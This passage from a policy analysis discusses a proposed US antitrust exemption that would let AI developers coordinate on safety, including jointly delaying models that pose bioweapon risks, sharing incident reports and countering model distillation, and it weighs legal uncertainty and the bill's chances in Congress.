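Suppose three developers want to delay their next models by 60 days because tests suggest that the models could help make biological weapons. They would first have to send the Department of Justice a written notice describing the danger and the planned delay, but they would not have to wait for its approval. If someone sued them, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce the danger, and that any other purpose made up no more than "an insubstantial part". They could therefore lose the exemption over an email from an executive who was glad of the extra time to sell an older model.

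The government could still ask a court to stop the delay if it was likely to increase the overall danger, for instance by letting a less careful company take the lead. But the public would not see the notice, because the bill exempts it from freedom of information requests, so customers might not learn why the models were late or that the companies had agreed to delay them. The bill also sets no maximum length for a delay. A stronger version could require the companies to publish a summary and renew the notice every few months.

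Even if the bill had been law, it would have covered the alleged agreement of 12 September only if the companies had first notified the Department of Justice. Its supporters include Google, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). Just Security also supports it, but its writers are not neutral, since their organisation advised the bill's sponsors.

The Senate version went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026), and a matching House bill went to the House Judiciary Committee. Attaching the text to a bill that Congress has to pass would be quicker. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The exemption could still be removed in negotiations, and in mid-September Claims Journal called the odds of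 any AI proposal passing by the end of 2026 slim.

### The law or uncertainty about it?

For incident reports and common tests, the larger obstacle is legal uncertainty. The law probably allows both, but a company's lawyers cannot be sure which arrangements a court would allow. According to Just Security, busy researchers may give up on an idea when the legal review takes too long.

The best evidence comes from distillation. The Frontier Model Forum's director told Congress that antitrust concerns had made its members cautious even about discussing how to identify companies that copy their models, and had kept them from discussing how to fight back. All of these developers lose money to copycats, so a lack of commercial interest cannot explain their reluctance. However, the Forum would benefit from an antitrust exemption, so it has a reason to emphasise the problem.

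Legal uncertainty has not stopped all cooperation. Without a waiver, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, the Forum's members shared collections of jailbreaks, and three rivals planned a standards authority. A company that would rather not share can also use legal risk as an excuse. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which supports the Banks–Schiff bill, argues that under the bill companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent" (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026).

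Uncertainty is probably the larger obstacle to minimum safeguards too, at least if the standard is open to everyone and lets companies exceed it. But antitrust law does not explain why existing promises are so weak. The White House arranged the September accord, and the companies still accepted no penalties. Any company could also adopt stricter safeguards on its own without breaking antitrust law.

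The law itself is the main obstacle to a joint delay, and clearer guidance might only confirm that. Its strictness is reasonable because customers could lose a great deal if the danger turned out to be small, and the companies deciding how long to wait would profit from the reduced competition. If the danger is as serious as Amodei believes, the benefits of a delay could still far outweigh the harms. Congress could allow or require such delays, which would leave the decision to people who do not sell AI.
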